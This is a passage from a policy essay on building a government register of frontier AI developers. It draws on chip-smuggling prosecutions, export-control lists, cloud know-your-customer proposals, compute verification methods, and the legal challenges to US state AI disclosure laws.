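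If an eight-chip server costs around $400,000, $510 million buys about 10,000 chips. A cluster of that many H100s would pass the European threshold in 29 days. So one intermediary could apparently move enough hardware to train a systemic-risk model in less time than the training would take, while the paperwork listed somebody else as the user.

The case also shows how people can fool an inspector. The conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers that looked real but didn't work. In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance team counted 2,107 machines, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December, before a visit by the Commerce Department, a security camera recorded a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, and others using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Sun allegedly answered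 the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. An inspector would have learned more by switching on a few of the machines than by counting them all.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and a third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

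In October 2026 US agents arrested the head of a Californian computer company over $300 million worth of servers that had allegedly gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). According to EconoTimes, the papers looked valid when the goods left because neither country needed a licence at the time. In Taiwan, prosecutors have charged nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips ended up in China.

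The total size of the smuggling trade is harder to establish. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, adds four American cases up to $974 million, but the sum mixes the value of hardware with wire payments, and most of it rests on allegations. It also leaves out undetected schemes. After the Hao Global case, AI policy analyst Lennart Heim asked how many similar cases there were, and no one has a good answer.

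### Listing the owners

A company on the Entity List can get round it without outside help by setting up an unlisted subsidiary, which is legally a separate company, and buying through that. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule. Any foreign company in which listed companies together hold 50 per cent or more would face the same restrictions as its listed owners.

The rule combines listed companies' stakes and applies through chains of ownership. If one listed company holds 30 per cent of a chip buyer and another holds 25 per cent, the total is 55 per cent and the restrictions apply. If a listed company holds 60 per cent of a holding company, which holds half of a laboratory, the restrictions also apply to the laboratory, although the listed company's indirect share is only 30 per cent. The automatic rule does not cover a buyer in which listed companies hold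 a combined 49 per cent.

BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, six weeks after publishing it, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two governments. China has its own list, and it extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US organisations by two months on the day the American extension took effect, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Neither side gave new evidence about the companies concerned. A government that controls a list can add names, remove them or leave them alone for reasons of state, so a safety regulator that wanted a reliable list would need some protection from this.

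The rule wouldn't have caught the two shell companies, Janford Realtor and Hao Global, because they were American companies owned by the people who ran them. They bought the chips with money from China, but funding a purchase doesn't make someone an owner of the buyer. The rule also leaves the seller to find out who owns its customer, which depends on company ownership registers that may be missing or wrong.

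BIS can also list addresses, which helps it deal with companies that keep changing their names. It can do this when several listed organisations share an address, or when it doesn't know the name of the company there. The licence requirement then covers everyone who uses the address. Moving premises takes longer than registering a new name. An AI register could easily borrow the idea, because a data centre with 10,000 chips is very hard to move, though a company could evade the listing with an invented address like Hao Global's.

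### Inspections and licences for whole countries

Inspecting buyers in person is the straightforward way to catch false papers, but even a large increase in visits would leave most buyers unchecked. In the years up to 2024, BIS completed about 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year across every kind of controlled good and every country, so few of them can have concerned AI chips. The dummy servers show that a single check may also involve thousands of machines and a well-prepared deception.

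Partly for this reason, the government has begun to rely less on names. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand generally requires a licence, even if the buyer is on no list. The firm in the Super Micro case would now have to ask permission first. Under a licence requirement for a whole country, as under the Chinese filing system, an unknown company has to wait until officials have looked at it.

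The same rule covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. A customer abroad can train a model on rented chips, and BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop such customers from getting round the limits on shipments. This half of the rule is more relevant to an AI register because it requires a data centre to know who its large customers are and who owns them.

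The buyer's identity still matters because of an exception. Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with a parent company there, don't need the new licence for the five countries, although the seller has to report the deal. Yet Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News investigation which found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A seller that relies on the exception therefore still has to establish who owns a US-based buyer.

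### What a leaky list is worth

The lists still make restricted chips harder to get. A company on the Entity List can't openly order them from Nvidia or its dealers. It has to pay middlemen, wait while the chips pass through another country, and risk losing them. Agents stopped two of Janford's four shipments, and in the Hao Global investigation they seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. The middlemen risk prison, in some cases for up to 20 years, and presumably charge more because of that risk.

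Listed companies also behave as if listing harms them. The 33 parties that came off the Unverified List did so because they or their governments cooperated with inspectors, which they had little reason to do if listing did them no harm. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule as part of a truce suggests that China's government expected the rule to do harm. The harm is limited, though, since servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars allegedly still reached China in three weeks.

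A developer that sells an AI model should find it harder to dodge designation than a smuggler does to dodge a chip ban. A chip smuggler can drop one company name and register another, because its customers don't care what it is called. The developer needs a name that customers recognise, along with staff, contracts and a record of reliable service, so it would lose much of its business by hiding behind a new shell company every few months. A laboratory that keeps its model to itself could change companies without losing customers.

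One way to reach that laboratory is to give developers a reason to be on the list. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments let companies gather very large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. A developer that refused would not be able to build the cluster it needed. The proposal applies the logic of the Validated End-User programme to developers at home as well as buyers abroad, and a shell company would gain nothing from it by staying unknown. Belfield would also bar states without certified regulation of their own from importing the chips.

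Belfield acknowledges that the proposal assumes frontier models will keep needing more computing power. On the projection Belfield uses, the largest training run of 2030 could take tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips. Supplying even ten million would take a thousand shipments the size of the alleged three-week one in the Super Micro case, so a control that some smugglers evade could still keep an unapproved company from training the very largest models. It would do much less to enforce a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, because one shipment of that size is enough to reach it.

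A list that determines who may build a large cluster is close to a licence to develop AI, which gives the officials who keep it a lot of power. The Entity List's voting rules would be a poor model for it, because a foreign chip buyer that one department distrusts can still sell other products, while a developer that couldn't get chips would have to stop training large models.

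## The case for building the list from what others can see

Self-declaration covers only developers who are willing to come forward, and officials can designate only those they already know about. A developer in neither group still needs thousands of chips, a building to keep them in and as much electricity as several thousand homes use. It usually gets these from other companies, whose records it can't edit. A register could start from those records, or from what anyone can see in a satellite image.

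Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, repeat the common argument that rules should be based on computing power because officials can detect it, count it and deny it to people. A developer can copy a dataset or an algorithm without anyone noticing, but it can't easily hide a building full of hot chips.

This works only for large amounts of compute. Scholefield and colleagues review one treaty proposal with a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would reach in 29 days. No supplier could usefully report every customer with one chip. The cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier examples would reach 10^25 FLOP in the same 29 days, and few customers rent a cluster that big.

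### What a cloud company can check

Banks must identify their customers before moving large sums for them, a duty known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. The government would set a compute threshold, at first roughly what the largest models of the day had needed, and any customer on course to exceed it would have to identify itself.

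The customer would give its company name, proof of incorporation, and the names of its directors and board members, along with the name, birth date, nationality and home address of each beneficial owner. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of a company or has "substantial control" over it. New York's 5 per cent rule catches smaller shareholders, but a control test could also reach a backer who runs a shell company without owning any of it. The cloud company would check the answers against government registries and ask what the computing is for and whether the customer plans to sublet it.

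After that, the cloud company keeps a running count of the customer's computation. Egan and Heim suggest issuing warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the level, and cutting off a customer that reaches it without completing the checks. If the level were 10^25 FLOP and a customer rented the 10,000 H100s, the warnings would come on days 15 and 24.

Those dates depend on the cloud company knowing how hard the chips are working, but its bills show only which chips the customer rented and for how long. If it assumes that every chip runs at its peak, it will count 10^25 FLOP in under 12 days, two and a half times too fast. Egan and Heim add that a customer's total, which includes experiments and repeated attempts, may be two to four times the compute used to train the model itself. Together, these could make the company's figure five to ten times too high. An overestimate does no harm if it only triggers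 an identity check, but nobody should copy it into a register as the model's training compute.

The scheme would also leave many developers off the government's list. Cloud companies would report only customers who match a "high-risk" profile, for example because they are on the Entity List, can't explain where their money comes from, or want far more computing than today's best models take. An American developer with ordinary investors could pass every check without officials hearing of it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) suggest that cloud companies also record and validate domestic customers who use compute at frontier levels. Officials could then compare these customers with the developers who have declared themselves and write to any who haven't.

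Heim and colleagues also looked at which records cloud companies already have and how easily a customer could falsify them.

| Record | Does the cloud company have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| The cluster's power use and network traffic | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, but training would probably slow down |
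| How busy each chip is | Some companies do | Partly, but training would probably slow down |
| The customer's code and training data | No | Not applicable |

These records are most reliable on how much computing a customer bought and least reliable on who the customer was. Hao Global's fake address, for example, would have fitted in the first row. Heim and colleagues recommend using the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. This would be far too expensive for every cloud customer but is affordable for the handful that rent thousands of chips.

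A customer could try to avoid the checks by splitting its order among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim think this is less of a danger than in banking, because a developer wants its chips in one closely connected cluster, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team rather than a web page. They also expect most customers to be either far below the level or well above it. For the remaining cases, they would have cloud companies compare customers. Competitors who share customer lists may break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names they have in common without showing each other the rest.

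Cloud companies would also have to do the checks properly, even at the risk of losing a valuable customer. Egan and Heim recount that few American banks complied with their reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks filed far more reports, and customers made much greater efforts to avoid being reported.

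### The American cloud rule

The US government came close to adopting part of this in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule with three main parts, according to the law firm Blank Rome. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programmes. The department could restrict certain foreigners' access to American cloud services. Cloud companies would also have to report any foreigner they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

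According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), each report would have given the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, and email, telephone and internet addresses. These details would be useful in a register, but the draft rule required them only for foreign customers, so an American start-up training the same model on the same chips would have gone unreported. BIS presented the proposal as a way to keep foreign hackers off American infrastructure.

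This rule, like the reporting rule for developers, was still a draft when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. The revocation removed the basis for reporting training runs, but the customer identification programme also rested on an order from Trump's first term, so a later administration would not need to start from scratch.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the export rule of November 2026, places a narrower duty on data centres, which must check their customers for owners in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies when such customers get more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation,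 that many chips would need nearly 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the duty starts well below the computing power a customer would need to train a systemic-risk model in a reasonable time.

The limit also covers "linked data centres" that work as a single unit, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer over several connected buildings. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence. Their applications should give American officials a fairly good list of Chinese companies that rent large clusters abroad, but the rule produces no such list of American, British or French companies.

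Any wider duty in the United States would have to respect the Constitution. Lu argues that the government can probably require cloud companies to report objective facts such as how much computing a customer used and for how long. Forcing them to hand over encrypted data might count as an unreasonable search, and forcing them to write decryption tools probably counts as compelled speech. The 2024 draft came close to these limits because it depended on what a model could do, which a cloud company can't learn from its billing records. A register limited to names, chips and hours is less likely to be unconstitutional.

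### Developers that own their chips

Some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centres, so they have no outside cloud company to report on them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the most advanced AI research takes place at the big cloud companies or in close partnership with them. They say a company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal, and Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies keep the same records on themselves. That is sensible, but records a company keeps on itself are still a form of self-declaration.

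A register of chips would help because most developers that own a data centre still buy the hardware from somebody else. The maker or dealer would report each large sale to an official body, with serial numbers, and the buyer would report when it resold or scrapped the chips. Officials could then add up each organisation's chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to combine chip registries with licences and a cap on how many operations each chip may perform. A register alone would be a much more modest measure because it wouldn't stop anyone from using a chip.

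Biden's order included a rough version of this in its duty to report very large clusters. Ansari gives the limit as 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking between the machines. That is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, which at 40 per cent utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The limit therefore suited the American threshold of 10^26 but was far too high for the European one of 10^25, which a cluster a tenth of that size would reach in the same time.

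The smuggling cases show where a chip register would fail. An inspector following its entries would have found the warehouses full of dummy servers, where the serial numbers were on stickers that a hair dryer could remove. An identity code inside the chip's circuits would be much harder to move, and the inspector could read it by switching the machine on. The register would also start with a large gap, because companies have already bought millions of chips and officials would have to ask the present owners what they have.

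Even a perfect chip register would show only who could have trained a frontier model. A company with 10,000 H100s may use them all year to answer users' questions. To find out whether it also trained a model, someone has to compare what the chips did with what the company says they did.

### Six ways to check a declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works out how to make that comparison. It deals with treaties between states that distrust each other, and assumes that a government might help its own companies cheat. A domestic register has weaker opponents but raises many of the same questions.

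Baker and colleagues separate checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. To check declared computing, an inspector needs to confirm that the model and its outputs came from the work the developer described, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rules require. To find undeclared computing, the inspector first confirms that the declarations account for everything known data centres did, then looks for hidden data centres and for large collections of chips scattered over many sites.

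Accounting for known data centres works like an audit. In a year, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 1.25 × 10^26 operations. Suppose their owner declares one training run of 10^25 operations and says that serving customers took another 6 × 10^25. That leaves 5.5 × 10^25 unexplained, enough to train five more models at the European threshold. Some of the chips may have been idle, but the electricity bill should then be lower.

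Baker and colleagues propose gathering evidence through six largely independent "layers". One uses security features inside the chips, which would log what each chip did. Another uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips so an inspector can check it against the declared work. A third uses sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much computing took place, while a small trusted cluster repeats parts of the declared training to check that the results match. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies.

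Each layer could in principle verify compliance without the others, so a developer would have to defeat all of them to cheat. If it built chips that misreport their activity, for instance, the power meter would still show a cluster running at full load, and the engineers would know what they had trained.

Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues say that cheats could probably get round the chip-based and device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they list the unsolved problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need far less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A frontier training run involves quite a lot of people, which helps inspectors.

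The framework covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. A run on 10,000 chips can already reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and newer chips will reach it sooner. A European regulator using these methods would therefore have to adapt them to smaller jobs than Baker and colleagues had in mind.

### What the hardware can show today

Ansari's review rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how close they are to working, on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are also the least mature. The ratings are more encouraging for a domestic register, which needs less than a treaty does.

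Cloud billing records could be used now because cloud companies already keep them. Their main weakness is that each company sees only its own customers and nothing that happens in a developer's own building. Ansari classes know-your-customer checks as "near-term", one step further from use. A single cloud company could introduce these checks without technical difficulty, but coordinating several companies would be hard.

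Power monitoring is also ready to use, at least for spotting large clusters. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a large language model from 2022 whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can use 168,000 kilowatt-hours a day, not counting cooling, which is about 47 times as much as BLOOM. An electricity company will notice a customer that large. There are also relatively few places to check. Egan and Heim cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, roughly what a large training run needed then, and only a minority of them held AI chips.

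But the electricity company can't tell what the customer is using the power for. Climate models and molecular simulations also run on large computers for weeks. According to Ansari, nobody has published figures on how often power monitoring would wrongly flag such work as AI training.

Cloud companies can do better because they also see network traffic and how busy the chips are. Ansari reports that software using these signals identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. That is accurate enough to be useful, though it would raise many false alarms. If a cloud company has 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are AI training, and the software is wrong about 5 per cent of each kind, it will flag 19 of the training jobs and 49 others. A small office can manage the 68 telephone calls needed to check them.

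The 95 per cent figure comes from customers who weren't trying to hide what they were doing. Nobody has systematically tested the software on training disguised as other work, and it does worse when a developer spreads the training over several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues expect disguising the training to slow it down, which would be expensive at this scale. A developer that only wants to avoid paperwork probably wouldn't bother, but one with a strong reason for secrecy might.

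A meter inside each chip that counts operations would settle most of these arguments, including the one about utilisation. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but engineers built them for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can tamper with them. Ansari considers them good enough for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate. A tamper-proof meter still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If work had begun in April 2026, when the review came out, the meters would be widespread some time between late 2031 and 2034.

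### Estimates by independent researchers

All of these methods need a law or at least a willing supplier. Independent researchers can work without either, and anyone can read what they publish. The best-known list of large models comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of models and their training compute.

When a developer discloses enough, Epoch can estimate a model's compute with the same two formulas as the European Commission. When a developer discloses little, Epoch bases its estimate on reports of the developer's hardware and spending, or compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. It labels each estimate confident, likely or speculative, depending on whether it could be off by a factor of up to about three, ten or thirty.

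These margins are realistic but wide. If Epoch's estimate for a model is 3 × 10^25 FLOP and could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true figure lies between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^26, a range that runs from below the European threshold to above the American one. An official couldn't fine a developer on this evidence but could reasonably ask it for its own figure. A developer that had filed a figure 50 times lower than Epoch's would need to explain the difference.

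Epoch also tracks large data centres, using satellite images, building and power permits, and company announcements. Cooling equipment is a helpful clue to how much power a site can use, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and the size of the equipment limits how much heat the site can remove. Each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them. Together they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about four days.

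When Epoch launched this tracker in November 2025, it covered an estimated 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. It concentrated on some of the biggest American sites, which are the easiest to find and the most likely places to train a frontier model. Chips in rented rooms inside ordinary data centres are much harder to spot from above. Satellite images don't show who is using the chips, so the researchers have to infer that from contracts and press reports.

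### The surveys of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, instead listed organisations by what they were trying to build. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to find every active project working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise.

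The researchers searched the web, Google Scholar, LinkedIn, the start-up database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, read the field's journal and conference papers, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had published anything in the previous three years, even a website update. They found 72 active projects in 37 countries, compared with 45 in 30 countries in 2017.

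Most of this growth came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues recounted the projects that had been active in 2017 and found 70. The first survey had tried to find them all but missed at least 25, more than a third. Some of the missed projects became publicly visible only after 2017. The researchers describe their own count of 72 as a lower bound too, partly because they searched mainly in English. They found only five projects based in China.

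The decision about whom to include is more instructive for a register. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that said they were working on AGI but showed no other sign of it, so they listed these in a separate appendix and didn't count them. This is a simple defence against overclaiming, and neither of the state laws has anything like it. It isn't strict, since the researchers did not require a project to show progress.

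Companies' descriptions of themselves still mattered a great deal. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, unless the projects explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one. The survey included OpenAI and DeepMind, which openly said they wanted to build AGI. It could have left out a company with equally large models that described its goals more modestly.

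A government register that uses a compute threshold avoids this problem, but the researchers couldn't have applied one. They wanted to know how capable each project was, but the facts they needed, such as funding and computing power, were often not public. They used the number of staff as a rough substitute, and by that measure the largest projects were more than 100 times the size of the smallest. Most of the 72 names would not interest an office looking for the five or ten American companies at the frontier.

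### Projects that leave no public trace

Researchers can list only what others let them see, and companies don't have to answer their questions. But an official who has their list can require answers where the law allows it. Satellite images and permits are also a reasonable place to start looking for the evidence of cost and energy use that the European Commission can rely on in a designation.

A developer that trains a model in its own data centre, never releases it and says nothing about it will escape most cloud checks and probably all the researchers' databases of models. It will still have bought chips and electricity and obtained planning permission. But officials can't tell from those records whether the building contains a secret frontier model or an unusually large number of ordinary ones. To find out, they would need to get inside or hear from someone who works there. Egan and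 Heim suggest paying for such information, as American law already does for tips about money laundering.

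## The case against a government register

Self-declaration, designation and outside evidence all miss some developers, often those with the most to hide. A critic can argue that an incomplete register is worse than none, because people will trust it. McKernon and colleagues, who want a registry, partly concede this when they list avoidance of reporting by developers as one of its risks.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a laboratory has trained a model above the threshold, and then finds that it hasn't filed. If 70 per cent of developers above the threshold file, the official should lower the estimate to about 3 per cent. But if the laboratory is secretive, and such laboratories file only 5 per cent of the time when they are above the threshold, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5 per cent. An official who treats the secretive laboratory like any other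 will underestimate the risk by a factor of about three.

The public may also mistake an entry in the register for approval. New York will publish the names of the companies that file, and nothing obvious stops a company from advertising that it is "registered with the Department of Financial Services". The department could reduce this risk by stating on the list that it has not checked the entries.

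Without a register, officials would depend on the news, which misses the same secretive laboratories that a register misses. The objection is therefore a weak reason to go without a register, though it is a good reason not to trust one too much. It is stronger when a legislature creates a register instead of requiring inspections and then considers the matter settled.

### A file worth stealing

McKernon and colleagues also list leaks of sensitive information among the risks, since a register puts facts about rival companies in one office. Elon Musk's company xAI has made a related complaint in court about a Californian law on training data. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its training datasets are valuable because they aren't public. That law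 requires publication, but theft from a confidential register could do the same damage.

How much a thief would gain depends on what the office collects. Most of New York's form covers names, owners and office addresses, which are of little use to a spy. It also includes three contacts at each developer, which would help an attacker send convincing fake messages to the right people. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the office will keep these contacts off the public list. A European notice would be more useful to a thief, because it can arrive before the model is finished and would show a rival roughly how large a model to expect. The abandoned federal rule would have created the most dangerous file, with details of how each developer guarded its models and the results of its weapons tests.

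Scrapping New York's register would leave the most sensitive documents in the office that keeps it. Every three months, each large developer must send that office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. A foreign intelligence service would surely rather have those summaries than a list of shareholders.

An office can also leave sensitive material with the developer. Developers in New York may black out trade secrets and security details in their public reports on new models if they justify the omission and keep the full text for five years. A register could apply the same rule to the records behind a compute figure. Because the developer would then be holding any evidence against itself, the office should at least take a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the contents.

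### The cost, and who pays it

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to the cost of SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before California enacted it. In *More on SB 53*, published in Out of Control, Chilson argues that the risks are small and that the law costs companies of every size more than it is worth. Chilson particularly dislikes the $500 million revenue threshold. A company near the threshold has a reason to stay below it, so fewer small developers may grow into rivals of the large ones. The threshold also counts revenue unrelated to AI. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospitals and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024, and any of them would take on the full duties if it trained a frontier model. Chilson expects nearly all of them to license somebody else's model instead.

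Most of these costs come from SB 53's safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower rules. Listing a developer's owners and offices in a register costs much less, and the amount is trivial compared with the developer's spending on compute. Reaching 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, or $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

New York's fee could matter more. If the office cost $10 million a year and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay about $1.7 million. That is about 0.3% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million, but 0.003% for one with $50 billion. Equal fees would favour the incumbents, as Chilson fears, but the department could charge in proportion to revenue instead.

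Members of Congress, as well as companies, object to the growing number of duties on developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July, partly to avoid differing state rules. A large developer that sells everywhere must already notify the European Commission of its largest models. From January it will also have to file in New York and report serious accidents there within a shorter deadline than California's.

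New York's legislature has reduced the overlap by copying California. Morrison Foerster finds that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and model reports, and that the disclosure statement is one of the few things only New York requires. For accident reports, New York's office may also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. A government running a register could likewise accept an entry that the developer has already filed with another government.

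Chilson also points out that SB 53 requires a new report when a model is substantially modified, but doesn't specify who must have modified it. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can't know what anonymous strangers do with them. A register of models would need a rule that only the developer's own changes affect a model's entry.

The other point concerns small companies, which both states excuse from the heaviest duties. Chilson writes that a very large model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". Chilson means this as a criticism of the law's logic, but it is also a good argument for asking small frontier developers for at least a name and telephone number, which New York does not do for its register.

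### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging California's AB 2013 on this principle. The law requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025 and asked the court to suspend the law during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 and complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

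xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The appeal appears to be still pending, and AB 2013 remains in force.

A broad victory for xAI could affect a register, though the suit doesn't concern one. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' fears that such a victory would put SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law at risk. Ben Rashkovich, whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, thinks the company may not want any government disclosure requirements for AI, but he expects the courts to lean towards California. The brief, which the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) also signed, calls disclosure the "lightest touch" form of AI regulation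 and notes that xAI has already complied without apparent harm. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the institute, which is devoted to free speech, also backs transparency laws because AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems.

The outcome depends heavily on which test the judges apply. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. For commercial speech, courts often use intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it without demanding more than necessary. The most lenient test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, lets the state require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, and most laws pass it. Bernal used intermediate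 scrutiny and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning.

A ruling of 9 November 2026 on two Californian climate laws gives a better idea of how a register would fare in court. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges let the state keep requiring large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But they held that California probably can't make companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of their climate-related financial risk. The judges objected to the risk assessments because companies would have had to predict future laws and lawsuits and make value judgements on a politically contested subject.

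A developer's name, owners and training compute look much more like a company's own emissions than like a forecast of climate risk. Compute has to be calculated, but so do emissions. The safety frameworks in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are more open to challenge, because a developer has to judge which of its models could cause a catastrophe. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements.

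Requiring developers to register models they keep for themselves is harder to defend on these grounds. Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products on the market. Customers can't buy a secret internal model, so a court might decide that a register entry about one is not commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. But governments have long required companies to register and file tax returns, and a judge would presumably hesitate to cast doubt on all such requirements.

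The climate ruling also bears on reports by cloud companies. The judges disliked the duty to report suppliers' emissions partly because companies would have had to seek data from other firms or rely on estimates. A cloud company has its own fairly exact records of the chips a customer rented, but it would have to guess what the customer used them for.

A court could block a sound register along with a weaker part of the same statute. The trial court must now decide whether it can separate the rule on suppliers' emissions from the rest of California's law. If it can't, California will probably lose the whole law for now. New York put its register in the same act as its requirements for safety frameworks. A separate statute would be safer, or the act could at least state clearly that the register remains in force if a court strikes down the rest. Ninth Circuit rulings don't bind courts in New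 York, and none of this affects the duty to notify the European Commission.

### Federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it (pre-emption). The Trump administration wants a single, light national standard and has spent a year attacking state AI laws without a statute to support it. In an order of 11 December 2025, the president created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. But the order does not itself override any state law, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* points out.

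The task force's work has not yet produced a ruling that would help predict how a register would fare in court. xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined two weeks later, arguing that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). It was the only state law that the president's order had singled out (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on the suits. In any case, an argument about discrimination rules would be hard to use against a form that asks who owns a company.

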